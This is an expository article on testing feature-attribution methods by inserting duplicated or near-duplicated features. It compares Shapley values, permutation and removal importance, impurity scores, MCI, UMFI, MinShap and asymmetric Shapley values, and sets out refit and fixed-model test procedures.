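# Testing feature-attribution methods with duplicated and correlated features

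## The duplicated-feature test and the methods it examines

Feature attribution methods score each input, or feature, of a predictive model by how much it matters to the model or to the underlying prediction problem. Dozens of such methods exist, based on different assumptions, and analysts seldom have correct scores to check the results against. The duplicated-feature test works around this by adding a copy of an existing feature, a change to the data that the analyst fully understands.

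Take a model that predicts the price of a house from its floor area and its age. An attribution method gives floor area a score of 6 and age a score of 4. The analyst pastes the floor-area column into the table a second time, under a new name, and computes the scores again for three inputs. Nobody has learned anything new about any house, since whoever knows the first column (the original) knows the second (the copy). The scores may change all the same. With invented numbers, the five possible outcomes look like this:

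| Outcome | Original | Copy | Age | Group total | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy | 6 | – | 4 | 6 | – |
| Divided | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Preserved | 6 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Reduced to zero | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Assigned arbitrarily to one copy | 6 or 0 | 0 or 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Moved to other inputs | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The group total is the combined importance of the original and all its copies. Spillover is the change in the importance of the other inputs, here age. More than one outcome can occur at once, as in the last row, where floor area loses importance to age and the two floor-area columns divide what remains. In the "arbitrary" row, an incidental detail such as the random seed may determine which column gets the 6.

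Researchers disagree about which row is correct. Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, defend a requirement they call duplication invariance, under which inserting a copy changes no existing input's score. A method that also treats identical columns alike must give the copy a 6 as well, which is the "preserved" row. The analyst also chooses whether to retrain the model on the widened table (a refit test) or to write the function by hand, so that its use of the copy is known (a fixed-model test).

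### Scores, correlation and redundancy

A local score concerns a single prediction, such as the price the model gives for one house. A global score describes how much an input matters across all the data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reserve "attribution" for local scores, but the wider sense is more useful here because analysts have run copy tests on both kinds. Global scores can also have different targets. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for computing importance scores, distinguish an input's importance to one fitted model, to the learning algorithm that produces models, and to the process that generated the data. An exact copy adds no information to that process, but it can easily change which model the algorithm fits.

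A copied input is both correlated with the original and redundant, but correlation and redundancy are different. Two inputs are correlated when their values tend to move together. An input is redundant when it carries no information about the target beyond what all the other inputs carry together. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, write this condition as $I(X_j;Y\mid X_{-j})=0$, where $X_j$ is the input, $X_{-j}$ is all the other inputs, $Y$ is the target and $I$ is conditional mutual information. Floor area and number of rooms are correlated, but neither has to be redundant, because among houses of equal area the number of rooms may still help predict the price.

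*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which the target equals $X_1$ exactly and $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus a little random noise. $X_2$ predicts the target well on its own but adds nothing once $X_1$ is known. An inserted input like $X_2$, which tracks the original closely but not exactly, is a near-copy. Its redundancy runs one way, because adding $X_1$ to $X_2$ still helps by removing the noise. With an exact copy the redundancy is mutual, so the analyst can delete either floor-area column without losing information, but not both. What an input adds to all the others is therefore different from its contribution in general, and a score can measure one or the other. *MinShap* (2026) makes the same distinction between selecting features and attributing importance to them. A redundant input may deserve a score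 of zero for selection and still receive a positive score for attribution.

### The families of scores

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a rule for sharing a joint payoff among players. In attribution the $d$ inputs, forming a set $N$, take the players' place. A value function $v(S)$ says how much a subset $S$ of the inputs is worth, and input $i$ receives

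$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the gain from adding $i$ to the subset. The weight is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the inputs are added in random order, so the score is the average gain over all orders. Suppose the average house price is 300 (in thousands) and the model predicts 360 for a certain house from its floor area and age. Knowing only the floor area raises the expected prediction to 350, and knowing only the age raises it to 320. Floor area adds 50 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 45. Age scores 15 by the same calculation, and the two scores sum to 60, the difference between the prediction and the average. This adding-up property, called efficiency, is one of four axioms that together uniquely determine the Shapley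 value. The others are symmetry (inputs that contribute equally to every subset score equally), dummy (an input that adds nothing to any subset scores zero) and additivity (scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores). SAGE, a global version, defines $v(S)$ as the improvement in the model's loss from using $S$, compared with a prediction that uses no inputs.

Permutation importance is the rise in a fixed model's error when the analyst shuffles one input's values among the rows. With $\hat f$ for the model, $L$ for the loss and $\tilde X_j$ for the shuffled input,

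$$\mathrm{PFI}_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,\hat f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,\hat f(X))\bigr].$$

Shuffling preserves the distribution of floor areas but breaks their relationship with the price. It also breaks their relationship with every other input, as Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) note in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*. If the table contains a copy of the floor-area column, a shuffled row can list 45 square metres in one column and 210 in the other. A conditional variant draws replacement values that are plausible given the other inputs.

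Removal importance, which the literature also calls ablation or leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), needs a second model. The analyst drops the input, trains again and records how much worse the new model $\hat f_{-j}$ does:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,\hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,\hat f(X))\bigr].$$

The formula differs from the previous one in a single term, but the difference matters a good deal for copies. After retraining, the model can use the remaining inputs in place of the missing one, but after shuffling it still relies on a column that is now noise.

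Impurity importance applies only to decision trees and to ensembles of them, such as random forests. A tree divides the training rows again and again, each time at a threshold on one input, and the training algorithm picks the division that most reduces impurity, which in regression is the variance of the target among the rows at that point (a node). For a node $t$ with $N(t)$ rows and two children $t_L$ and $t_R$, the reduction is

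$$\Delta(t)=\mathrm{Imp}(t)-\frac{N(t_L)}{N(t)}\mathrm{Imp}(t_L)-\frac{N(t_R)}{N(t)}\mathrm{Imp}(t_R).$$

*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) gives the usual formula for the score, also known as mean decrease in impurity (MDI). It adds up the reductions at every node that splits on input $k$, weights each by the node's share of the $n$ training rows, and averages over the $T$ trees:

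$$\mathrm{MDI}_k=\frac1T\sum_{\text{trees}}\;\sum_{t\text{ splits on }k}\frac{N(t)}{n}\,\Delta(t).$$

Each node in a random forest considers only a random subset of the inputs, so duplicating floor area gives it a second chance of being considered. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved that when the inputs are independent and do not interact, impurity-based importance splits the variance of the output into a clearly identified share for each input. When inputs are dependent, Scornet regards variable importance as intrinsically ill-defined.

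Gradient-based scores suit neural networks and other differentiable functions. The plainest is the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the input under study, which for a linear function $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is just the weight $w_i$. Gradient-times-input multiplies the derivative by $x_i$. Integrated gradients compares the input with a chosen baseline $x'$ and accumulates the derivative along the straight line between them:

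$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Sarpong and Commey illustrate why the integral is used with $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. The function increases by about 0.993 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, but it has flattened out by 1, where its derivative is only about 0.034. Integrating the derivative from 0 to 1 recovers the full increase. All three scores use only the function, the input and sometimes a baseline, so correlations in the data affect them only through the trained model.

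### Filling in the missing inputs

Shapley's formula leaves the value function open, and for a trained model the choice is awkward. The model needs a number for every input, so an analyst who wants the worth of a subset has to put something in the remaining slots. Two answers dominate. The conditional value function fills in the missing inputs with values that are plausible given the known ones; the interventional value function, also known as marginal, draws them without regard to the known ones:

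$$v_{\mathrm{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\mathrm{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of missing inputs. For independent inputs the two coincide.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the smallest case in which the conditional and interventional value functions differ. Two inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and are always equal, and the function is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so it never uses the second. When both inputs equal 1, both value functions give ½ if neither input is known, and 1 if the first input or both are known. They differ when only the second input is known. The conditional function gives 1, because a second input of 1 implies a first input of 1. The interventional function gives ½, because it averages over the first input regardless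 of the second. With the conditional values, Shapley's formula gives each input a score of ¼, while with the interventional values it gives ½ to the first and 0 to the second.

With imperfect correlation the gap opens gradually. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, takes a linear model $\beta_0+\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2$ whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and obtains the conditional score

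$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2).$$

The interventional score is the first term alone. If the model doesn't use $X_1$, so that $\beta_1=0$, the conditional score is still $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$. The dummy axiom still holds, because it applies to the value function rather than the model, and $X_1$ contributes to the conditional value function by helping to predict $X_2$.

The interventional function can evaluate the model on inputs that cannot occur, such as a first input of 0 with a second input of 1 in the example just given, or a child below driving age with a driver's licence in Rozenfeld's illustration. A conditional function avoids these but requires a model of how the inputs depend on one another, for every subset of them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, base the choice on whether the analyst wants attributions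 that are true to the model or true to the data. In practice, the choice often depends on the software's default. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for tree ensembles, default to the interventional version.

Even "interventional" covers more than one procedure. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) observe in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that KernelSHAP, a general-purpose estimator, draws the missing inputs jointly, while an earlier method called Quantitative Input Influence draws each one separately. This matters for a copy test because, when both floor-area columns are missing, a joint draw keeps them equal, while separate draws let them differ.

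### The test as a sanity check

A sanity check tests a property that any acceptable method must have. A method that fails is unfit for the purpose that requires the property, but one that passes may still give wrong scores for other reasons.

The best-known checks of this kind come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which studied methods that mark the parts of an image relevant to a classifier's output. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer downwards or one layer at a time, and compared the maps from before and after. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change substantially. The second test trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Shuffling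 destroys the relation between images and labels, so a method whose maps stay the same cannot be explaining that relation. Adebayo and colleagues described this reasoning in terms of invariances, the changes to data or model that leave a method's output unchanged. An analyst can reject a method if it has an invariance that the task cannot tolerate. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) proposed running the checks on purpose-built tasks, to control for features of the data that might confound the results.

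Randomisation tests destroy something the model has learned, and a method passes if its scores change substantially in almost any way. Duplicating a feature leaves the available information intact, and the analyst must specify beforehand how the new scores should relate to the old ones. For example, the feature's original score might be split equally between the two copies, or the scores might not change at all. A method can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. The two kinds of test also catch different faults. A method that ignores the model and gives every input a score of 1 fails both randomisation tests but satisfies duplication invariance.

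### Origins

This problem was known in linear regression, as collinearity, before machine learning researchers took up explanation. When predictors carry the same information, the data do not determine the coefficients uniquely, so the coefficients are no longer a usable measure of importance. Kruskal in 1987 and Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001 proposed using Shapley's rule to divide a linear model's explained variance, $R^2$, among the predictors.

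Random forests brought the question to a wider audience. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) traces both of the forest's standard importance scores to Leo Breiman, permutation importance to a 2001 paper and impurity importance to work from 2003. Archer and Kimes, Strobl, Nicodemus, and Toloşi and Lengauer, among others, then ran simulations to see how correlated predictors affected the scores. When Gregorutti and colleagues reviewed this work in 2013, they found no consensus on how to interpret importance under correlation, which they attributed partly to the lack of any theory. They developed some theory for permutation importance in additive models.

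Shapley-based explanation of machine-learning models became popular after Lundberg and Lee's 2017 SHAP paper, and by about 2020 identical columns had become a common example in debates about it. Kumar and colleagues added a third input, always equal to the second, to a two-input model and questioned whether the pair should count as one player or two. In the 2020 preprint of *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav and colleagues turned the example into a procedure in which they computed the scores, duplicated the top-ranked feature three times, and computed the scores again.

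Later tests differ in how they create the duplicate and in which result they count as correct. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) adds a near-copy, $x_3=x_1+\epsilon$ with very small noise, to a problem where $y=x_1+x_2$, and requires $x_1$ to stay exactly as important as $x_2$. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (2023) includes a weaker condition among its tests: cloning a variable must not raise the score of the original. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) replaces one existing input with increasingly close versions of another, rather than adding a column, and measures how much the attributions change. The two inputs are expected to end up with equal scores.

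## Deciding what a copied feature should score

Before running a copy test, an analyst has to decide what a copied feature should score, which depends on what the scores are for. An engineer checking a price model wants to know which columns it uses. A scientist uses a model to learn what information each measurement carries about the real-world outcome. Someone shortening a survey wants to know which questions can be dropped. In the preprint of *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav and colleagues give the example of genes with highly correlated expression levels. These genes are equally important to the scientist because they carry the same information about the disease, but the engineer cares only about the ones the model uses.

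### The expected score for each purpose

Suppose a linear model multiplies floor area by 2, and this contributes 6 to the prediction for one house. After retraining on the widened table, the model multiplies the original by $w_1$ and the copy by $w_2$. As long as $w_1+w_2=2$, its predictions for real houses don't change, because the two columns are always equal. The engineer's scores should follow the weights, giving $3w_1$ for the original and $3w_2$ for the copy. Weights of 2 and 0 give scores of 6 and 0, equal weights give 3 and 3, and weights of 3 and −1 give 9 and −3. Each pair is correct for its own model, and only the total of 6 is the same for all three. The engineer therefore has to know the function to state the expected scores, which is a good reason to use a fixed-model test or at least to read off the weights after a refit. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel,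 Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) illustrates this with two penalised regressions on identical columns. The lasso puts all the weight on one column and ridge regression splits it equally, though the two models make the same predictions.

Some researchers disagree even about what "uses" should mean. A function may ignore a column that is closely correlated with one it relies on. Of the two value functions, only the conditional one can credit the ignored column. Kumar and colleagues report that researchers looking for hidden proxies, as in redlining, want the column to receive credit, while others find this paradoxical.

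For the scientist, no particular trained model matters. Catav and colleagues define the worth of a set of inputs $S$ as its universal predictive power, the improvement of the best predictor that uses only $S$ over the best constant guess:

$$\nu(S)=\min_{c}\mathbb{E}[\ell(c,Y)]-\min_{g\in G(S)}\mathbb{E}[\ell(g(X),Y)],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $G(S)$ contains the predictors restricted to $S$. If $x'$ is a copy of $x$, then $\nu(S\cup\{x'\})=\nu(S\cup\{x\})=\nu(S\cup\{x,x'\})$ for every $S$. The columns are interchangeable, so their scores should tie. This doesn't yet fix the level, since 3 each and 6 each are both ties. Nor do the two columns need identical values. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) calls two inputs totally redundant with respect to the target when either can replace the other in any context without loss of information about the outcome. A floor-area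 column with a random serial number appended to every entry would qualify.

For feature selection, either column can be removed as long as the other stays. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, propose a minimal axiom under which an input scores zero exactly when it is redundant given the others. Under this axiom, an original and its copy both score zero. If the duplicated feature is floor area, an analyst who deleted every column that scored zero would lose it altogether. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no input is an exact function of the others, and they suggest filtering out repeated columns or choosing a representative beforehand. Selection should return a set containing either column but not both, which two separate scores can't express.

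With an original score of 6, the expectations are:

| Purpose | Original | Copy | What determines the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the model | $3w_1$ | $3w_2$ | The weights after training |
| Explain the data | 3 or 6 | Same as the original | Whether the scores have to share out a fixed total |
| Select inputs | 0 | 0 | Each column is dispensable while the other remains |

No single score can serve both the engineer and the scientist, even when the model predicts perfectly. Harel and colleagues prove this with a pair of copies. Let two identical inputs, $f_0$ and $f_1$, fully determine the target. Model $M_0$ uses only $f_0$, model $M_1$ uses only $f_1$, and both predict without error. Suppose that a perfect model's scores must equal the scores for the data, and that an input with no effect on a model's output must score zero for that model. Since $M_0$ ignores $f_1$, the data score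 of $f_1$ must be zero. The same argument applied to $M_1$ gives $f_0$ a data score of zero. Neither input would then count as important in the data, although each predicts the target perfectly. Conditional Shapley values avoid the contradiction because they don't follow the rule about ignored inputs. They credit both inputs whichever one the model uses, so an engineer can't use them to tell $M_0$ from $M_1$.

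### Three requirements that cannot all hold

Whether tied columns should split the credit or each keep all of it is a separate decision. Three requirements affect it, each appealing by itself: efficiency (the scores add up to the total worth), equal scores for identical columns, and duplication invariance.

If a table has a single input worth 1, efficiency gives that input a score of 1. Adding a copy leaves the total worth at 1, so the two scores must add up to 1, and since they are equal, each is ½. Duplication invariance, however, requires the original to keep its score of 1. The copy must then also score 1, so the scores add up to 2, which contradicts efficiency.

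Adding other inputs to the table doesn't help. Let the existing scores be $s_1,\dots,s_d$, adding up to $\nu(N)$, where $N$ is the set of all inputs. A copy leaves the total worth at $\nu(N)$. If all the existing scores stay put, the copy's score is

$$\nu(N)-\sum_{i=1}^{d}s_i=0,$$

and the tie then requires the original to have scored zero all along. The three requirements are compatible only for inputs that had no importance to begin with.

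Any two of efficiency, the tie and duplication invariance can hold together. Shapley values with the worth function $\nu$ satisfy efficiency and the tie. A method can satisfy the tie and duplication invariance by letting the total grow, or efficiency and duplication invariance by giving the original all the credit and the copy none. The tie may seem the hardest to give up, and *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* makes it an axiom that an explanation must not systematically favour one of two perfectly redundant inputs. The tie doesn't follow from stability, because adding a constant bonus to one input of the pair breaks the tie but leaves the explanation exactly as stable under small changes to the data point. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a related result for rankings in *The Attribution Impossibility*, using the proof checker Lean. They showed that with collinear features,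 no ranking can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and also order every pair.

Dividing the credit among copies lets readers treat the scores as shares of a total. If floor area and age are together worth 10, the scores add up to 10 however many times someone copies the floor-area column. But dividing the credit can hide a mechanism that a scientist has measured many times. Catav and colleagues describe a biologist who suspects that a biochemical pathway contributes to a disease and therefore measures many metabolites from it. The more she measures, the less each one scores, so she may overlook the pathway because she investigated it so thoroughly. In their numerical example, the target is $f_1\wedge(f_2\vee f_3)$, with three binary inputs and mutual information as the worth. Shapley's formula gives 0.65 to $f_1$ and 0.15 to each of the others. Adding three more copies of $f_1$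 lowers the score of each of its four columns to 0.15, below the 0.18 that $f_2$ and $f_3$ each receive.

Someone who favors dividing the score can answer that the biologist should add up the group's scores. The four columns total about 0.60, most of the original 0.65. But she has to know which columns belong together, which is easy when the analyst pasted in the copy but hard with several thousand correlated genes.

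Divided credit can also mislead an auditor. Kumar and colleagues imagine a sensitive input that is perfectly correlated with a supposedly harmless one. Two fairness audits of effectively the same function produce different figures, depending on whether the auditor counts the second input separately.

### Preserving the score: MCI

Catav and colleagues' answer is Marginal Contribution Feature Importance (MCI), which keeps the tie and duplication invariance and gives up the fixed total. They begin from three axioms for scores that explain data:

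1. Marginal contribution: an input scores at least as much as it adds to all the other inputs together.
2. Elimination: removing inputs from the table can't raise the score of an input that remains.
3. Minimalism: among all scores that satisfy marginal contribution and elimination, the right one is the smallest.

Elimination rests on the idea that a feature may be informative only in combination with others. Suppose the target records whether two coin flips match. Neither flip alone helps predict the target, but together they determine it. Removing one flip can therefore hide the other's importance, but on this view it should never add to it.

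Exactly one score satisfies all three axioms, the largest gain that an input adds to any subset:

$$\mathrm{MCI}(f)=\max_{S\subseteq N}\bigl[\nu(S\cup\{f\})-\nu(S)\bigr].$$

The proof starts with the subset $S^*$ to which $f$ adds the most. Deleting every input except $f$ and the members of $S^*$ leaves a table in which $S^*$ contains all the other inputs, so by the marginal contribution axiom $f$ scores at least its gain over $S^*$. By the elimination axiom, its score in the full table is at least as high. Any score that obeys both axioms is therefore at least the maximum gain. The maximum gain also obeys both, so it is the smallest such score, as the minimalism axiom requires.

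Suppose floor area alone is worth 7, age alone 5 and the two together 10. Floor area adds 7 to the empty set and 5 to age, so its MCI, the larger gain, is 7. Age adds 5 to the empty set and 3 to floor area, so its MCI is 5. Shapley's formula averages these gains and gives 6 for floor area and 4 for age. If we add a copy of floor area, the MCI scores are 7 for floor area, 7 for its copy and 5 for age.

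Adding a copy of an input never changes an existing input's MCI score. Every new subset contains the copy. If the subset lacks the original, replacing the copy with the original gives an old subset of equal worth. If it already contains the original, removing the copy does the same. Every other input therefore has the same possible gains as before. The original's only new gains are zeros, because it adds nothing to a subset that contains its copy. These zeros can lower its Shapley value, which is an average of gains, but not its MCI score, which is the maximum.

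The drawback is that MCI scores can't be read as shares. In the house example they add up to 12 before the copy and 19 after it, against a total worth of 10. Catav and colleagues prove that MCI scores are super-efficient in general, meaning that the scores in any subset add up to at least the worth of that subset. Preserving credit thus counts the same information again with every copy, and a list of the ten most important inputs could contain floor area ten times. MCI can be defended on the grounds that each score separately measures the most its column could contribute, so the scores need not add up to the total. Reyero Lobo and colleagues make a similar point about house prices, where number of rooms and surface area overlap. Discounting both makes sense for someone measuring unique contributions but may be undesirable for someone who wants useful predictors.

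MCI also lacks additivity, and Harel and colleagues show that, as a result, an input's global score need not equal the average of its local scores. Suppose that for one data point an input adds 0 by itself and 1 after a second input, and for another data point it adds 1 by itself and 0 after the second input. Its largest gain is 1 at each point, so both local scores are 1. Averaged over the two points, it adds 0.5 in either position, so its global score is 0.5.

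Computing MCI exactly also becomes impractical with many inputs, because the number of subsets doubles with each one. Sampling the subsets gives only a lower bound on the maximum. When inputs have diminishing returns, each adding less the more of the others are present, the best subset is always the empty one. MCI then equals $\nu(\{f\})$, the score an analyst would get by testing each column alone, as with the 7 and the 5 above. Searching over subsets is therefore useful only when some inputs add more in the presence of others.

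### Removing the overlap: UMFI

A column can be redundant without being a copy of any one input. Suppose the inputs are two fair coin flips and the target is the second flip. The first flip is irrelevant and has an MCI of zero. Now add a column, computed from the two flips, that records whether they match. A predictor that has only this new column can determine the target once it is given the first flip, so the first flip's MCI rises from zero to the full worth of the target. Duplication invariance doesn't rule this out, since the new column duplicates neither flip.

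In *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, Janssen, Guan and Robeva base their method, UMFI, on a wider invariance axiom, which requires that adding any deterministic function of the existing inputs leave all existing scores unchanged. They also require that an input and its duplicate score the same. They keep MCI's elimination axiom and add a "blood relation" axiom, under which an input scores above zero exactly when a directed causal path connects it with the target or the two share a common cause.

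UMFI doesn't search over subsets. To score $x_i$, the analyst transforms the inputs into a cleaned set $S_i$ that is independent of $x_i$ but that, together with $x_i$, retains all their information about the target. The score is

$$\mathrm{UMFI}(x_i)=\nu(S_i\cup\{x_i\})-\nu(S_i).$$

One way to clean the data is linear regression. After centring all columns on their means, it replaces every other column $x_k$ with $x_k-\beta_kx_i$, where $x_i$ is the feature being scored and $\beta_k$ is the slope of $x_k$ on $x_i$. A copy of $x_i$ has a slope of 1, so it becomes zero everywhere and the original scores as if the copy had never been inserted. Scoring the copy removes the original in the same way, so the two get the same score.

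The UMFI paper's near-copy simulation sets $y=x_1+x_2$ and $x_3=x_1+\epsilon$, where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ are independent standard normal variables and $\epsilon$ is drawn from $\mathcal N(0,0.01)$. Cleaning $x_3$ of $x_1$ leaves only noise unrelated to $y$, so $x_1$ should still tie with $x_2$. Janssen and colleagues generated 1,000 rows, estimated $\nu$ with random forests and repeated the procedure 100 times. UMFI with linear regression scored $x_1$ and $x_2$ about equally. MCI, and a version of UMFI that cleans the data by optimal transport, scored $x_2$ slightly higher than $x_1$. MCI also gave some importance to the irrelevant $x_4$, which both versions of UMFI scored close to zero. The axiom doesn't cover this case, because $x_3$ contains noise and so can't be computed from the other columns, but the simulation shows that the invariance holds approximately for a very close copy.

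UMFI was also much faster. In one hour on the same computer, exact MCI handled 19 inputs and UMFI handled between 3,000 and 4,000, though UMFI's scores varied more from run to run.

A weakness in the definition is that more than one cleaned set can qualify, and different sets can give the same feature different scores. In the coin example, the second flip is a valid cleaned set because it is independent of the first, and using it gives the first flip a score of zero. The match column is also independent of the first flip, and the two together determine the target, so it is equally valid, but using it gives the first flip the full score. The proof of UMFI's invariance relies on using the same cleaned set before and after the redundant column is added. An actual cleaning procedure has to choose consistently, and a copy test is one way to check whether it does.

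### Giving redundant inputs nothing: MinShap

For selection, *MinShap* replaces Shapley's average with the minimum, so that an input scores above zero only if it adds something to every subset of the others. Zheng and Raskutti illustrate this with a causal chain $X_1\to X_2\to X_3\to Y$. $X_1$ has variance 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus fresh noise of variance 1. Measuring worth by explained variance, and adding MCI for comparison, gives:

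| Input | Average gain (Shapley) | Largest gain (MCI) | Smallest gain (MinShap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2/6 | 1 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 5/6 | 2 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 11/6 | 3 | 1 |

Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing, and only the minimum shows this. The argument for MinShap is that an analyst can't tell from a positive Shapley value whether an input is safe to drop.

Adding a copy of $X_3$ shows the limit of this approach. MCI scores the four columns 1, 2, 3 and 3. MinShap scores all of them zero, because $X_3$ and its copy now make each other redundant. Each zero is correct in the sense that any single column can be removed without hurting prediction, but removing all four leaves nothing to predict from. *MinShap* equates its set of non-redundant inputs with the smallest sufficient set only under the assumption that the smallest set is unique, and an exact copy violates this assumption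 by creating two such sets. An analyst can still use the scores by deleting one column at a time and recomputing after each deletion.

The minimum also depends on a condition called null monotonicity, which requires that an input that adds nothing to some subset add nothing to any larger one. Harel and colleagues give an example where this fails. Smoking causes cancer and makes people chew gum, and doctors recommend gum for earache. Earache alone doesn't help predict cancer. But gum chewers without earache are more likely to be smokers than those with it, so earache helps predict cancer once gum chewing is known. If the table doesn't record smoking, earache has a minimum gain of zero, yet dropping it makes the predictions worse.

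### Crediting the cause: asymmetric Shapley values

The remaining option is to break the tie on purpose. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, argue that if one input is known to be the deterministic causal ancestor of another, an analyst might want to give it all the importance and its descendant none. Shapley's formula weights all orders of the inputs equally. Frye and colleagues allow any weights $w(\pi)$ on the orders $\pi$ that are non-negative and sum to 1:

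$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\bigl[v(\text{inputs up to and including }i)-v(\text{inputs before }i)\bigr].$$

Asymmetric Shapley values keep efficiency and the dummy axiom but drop symmetry. The "distal" version gives weight only to feature orderings that place known causes before their effects. The "proximate" version reverses this and favours immediate causes. Frye and colleagues tried the distal version on a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight inputs, which included marital status, education and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts several of the later inputs that the model relies on.

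For a pasted column the order is obvious, since the original came first. With the house figures of 7, 5 and 10, three orders place the original, floor area, before the copy, and the copy adds nothing in any of them. Floor area adds 7 in the two orders where it precedes age and 5 in the one where it follows, so it averages 6.33. Age averages 3.67. Without the copy, their scores were 6 and 4. When all the permitted orders have equal weight, a copy can change the other scores because it changes how often floor area comes before age, although Kumar and colleagues write that a redundant descendant leaves the remaining scores unchanged. Allowing only orders in which the copy comes immediately after the original gives 6 for the original, 0 for the copy and 4 for age, which restores duplication invariance.

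Asymmetric values are most convincing when the features have a real causal order. Two thermometers in the same room may give identical readings, but neither causes the other, so the analyst has to invent any order between them. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python that computes these values, requires the user to supply at least a partial causal ordering and to group inputs that should be treated equally. An analyst who puts both thermometers in the same group is again dividing the credit between them.

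## Making the copies, the controls and the score

The steps of a copy test are:

1. State the expected scores for the original, the copy and the other inputs.
2. Compute baseline scores on the existing table.
3. Insert the copy.
4. Retrain the model on the widened table, or write a function that accepts the extra column.
5. Compute the scores again with the same method, settings and evaluation rows.
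6. Repeat with different random seeds.
7. Compare the change with the expected change, and with the change that an uninformative column causes.

The analyst has to set the requirement before seeing the results, because almost any result suits some purpose. An analyst who sees floor area's attribution fall from 6 to 3 before setting one can justify calling the result either a pass or a failure.

### Refitting the model or fixing it

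A refit test covers the whole workflow, so its result can combine two changes. Training on the widened table may produce a different function, and the attribution method may also score the original feature differently because the table now contains a copy. When floor area's score falls from 6 to 3, the scores alone can't show whether the new model moved half its weight to the copy or still uses only the original, with the method crediting the copy because the two are correlated.

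It isn't always obvious which test a researcher has run. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, pasted exact copies of features into a table describing Windows programs and scored the features of tree-based malware detectors. Their results are best read as those of a refit test, although they describe the detectors as fixed, because they explain the results by which of several identical columns the trees split on, and a tree makes that choice during training. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, use "fixed" more narrowly, to mean only that every attribution method scores the same trained model. The methods can therefore be compared, but the model can still change as the number of copies grows.

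The function in a fixed-model test need not be a toy. An existing price model $f$ will do, with a line of code around it that determines which column reaches it. Writing $x$ for the original and $x'$ for the copy, and leaving out the other inputs, three useful versions are

$$g_1=f(x),\qquad g_2=f(x'),\qquad g_3=f\!\left(\frac{x+x'}{2}\right).$$

The models $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ give the same prediction whenever $x'=x$, as it does for every real house. Their predictions differ only when a method feeds them unequal values. If the original column contains 100 square metres and the copy contains 200, $g_1$ predicts the price of a 100-square-metre house, $g_2$ that of a 200-square-metre house and $g_3$ that of a 150-square-metre house. Any difference in the attributions a method gives for the three models must therefore come from inputs that can't occur in the data. Interventional Shapley values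 differ among the models, while conditional Shapley values don't.

Averaging the inputs and averaging the predictions can give different results. Suppose $f$ adds a premium for houses above 150 square metres. With 100 in one column and 220 in the other, $g_3$ averages them to 160 and adds the full premium, whereas $\tfrac12[f(x)+f(x')]$ adds half of it. Both are legitimate fixed models, but the analyst should record which one the test used.

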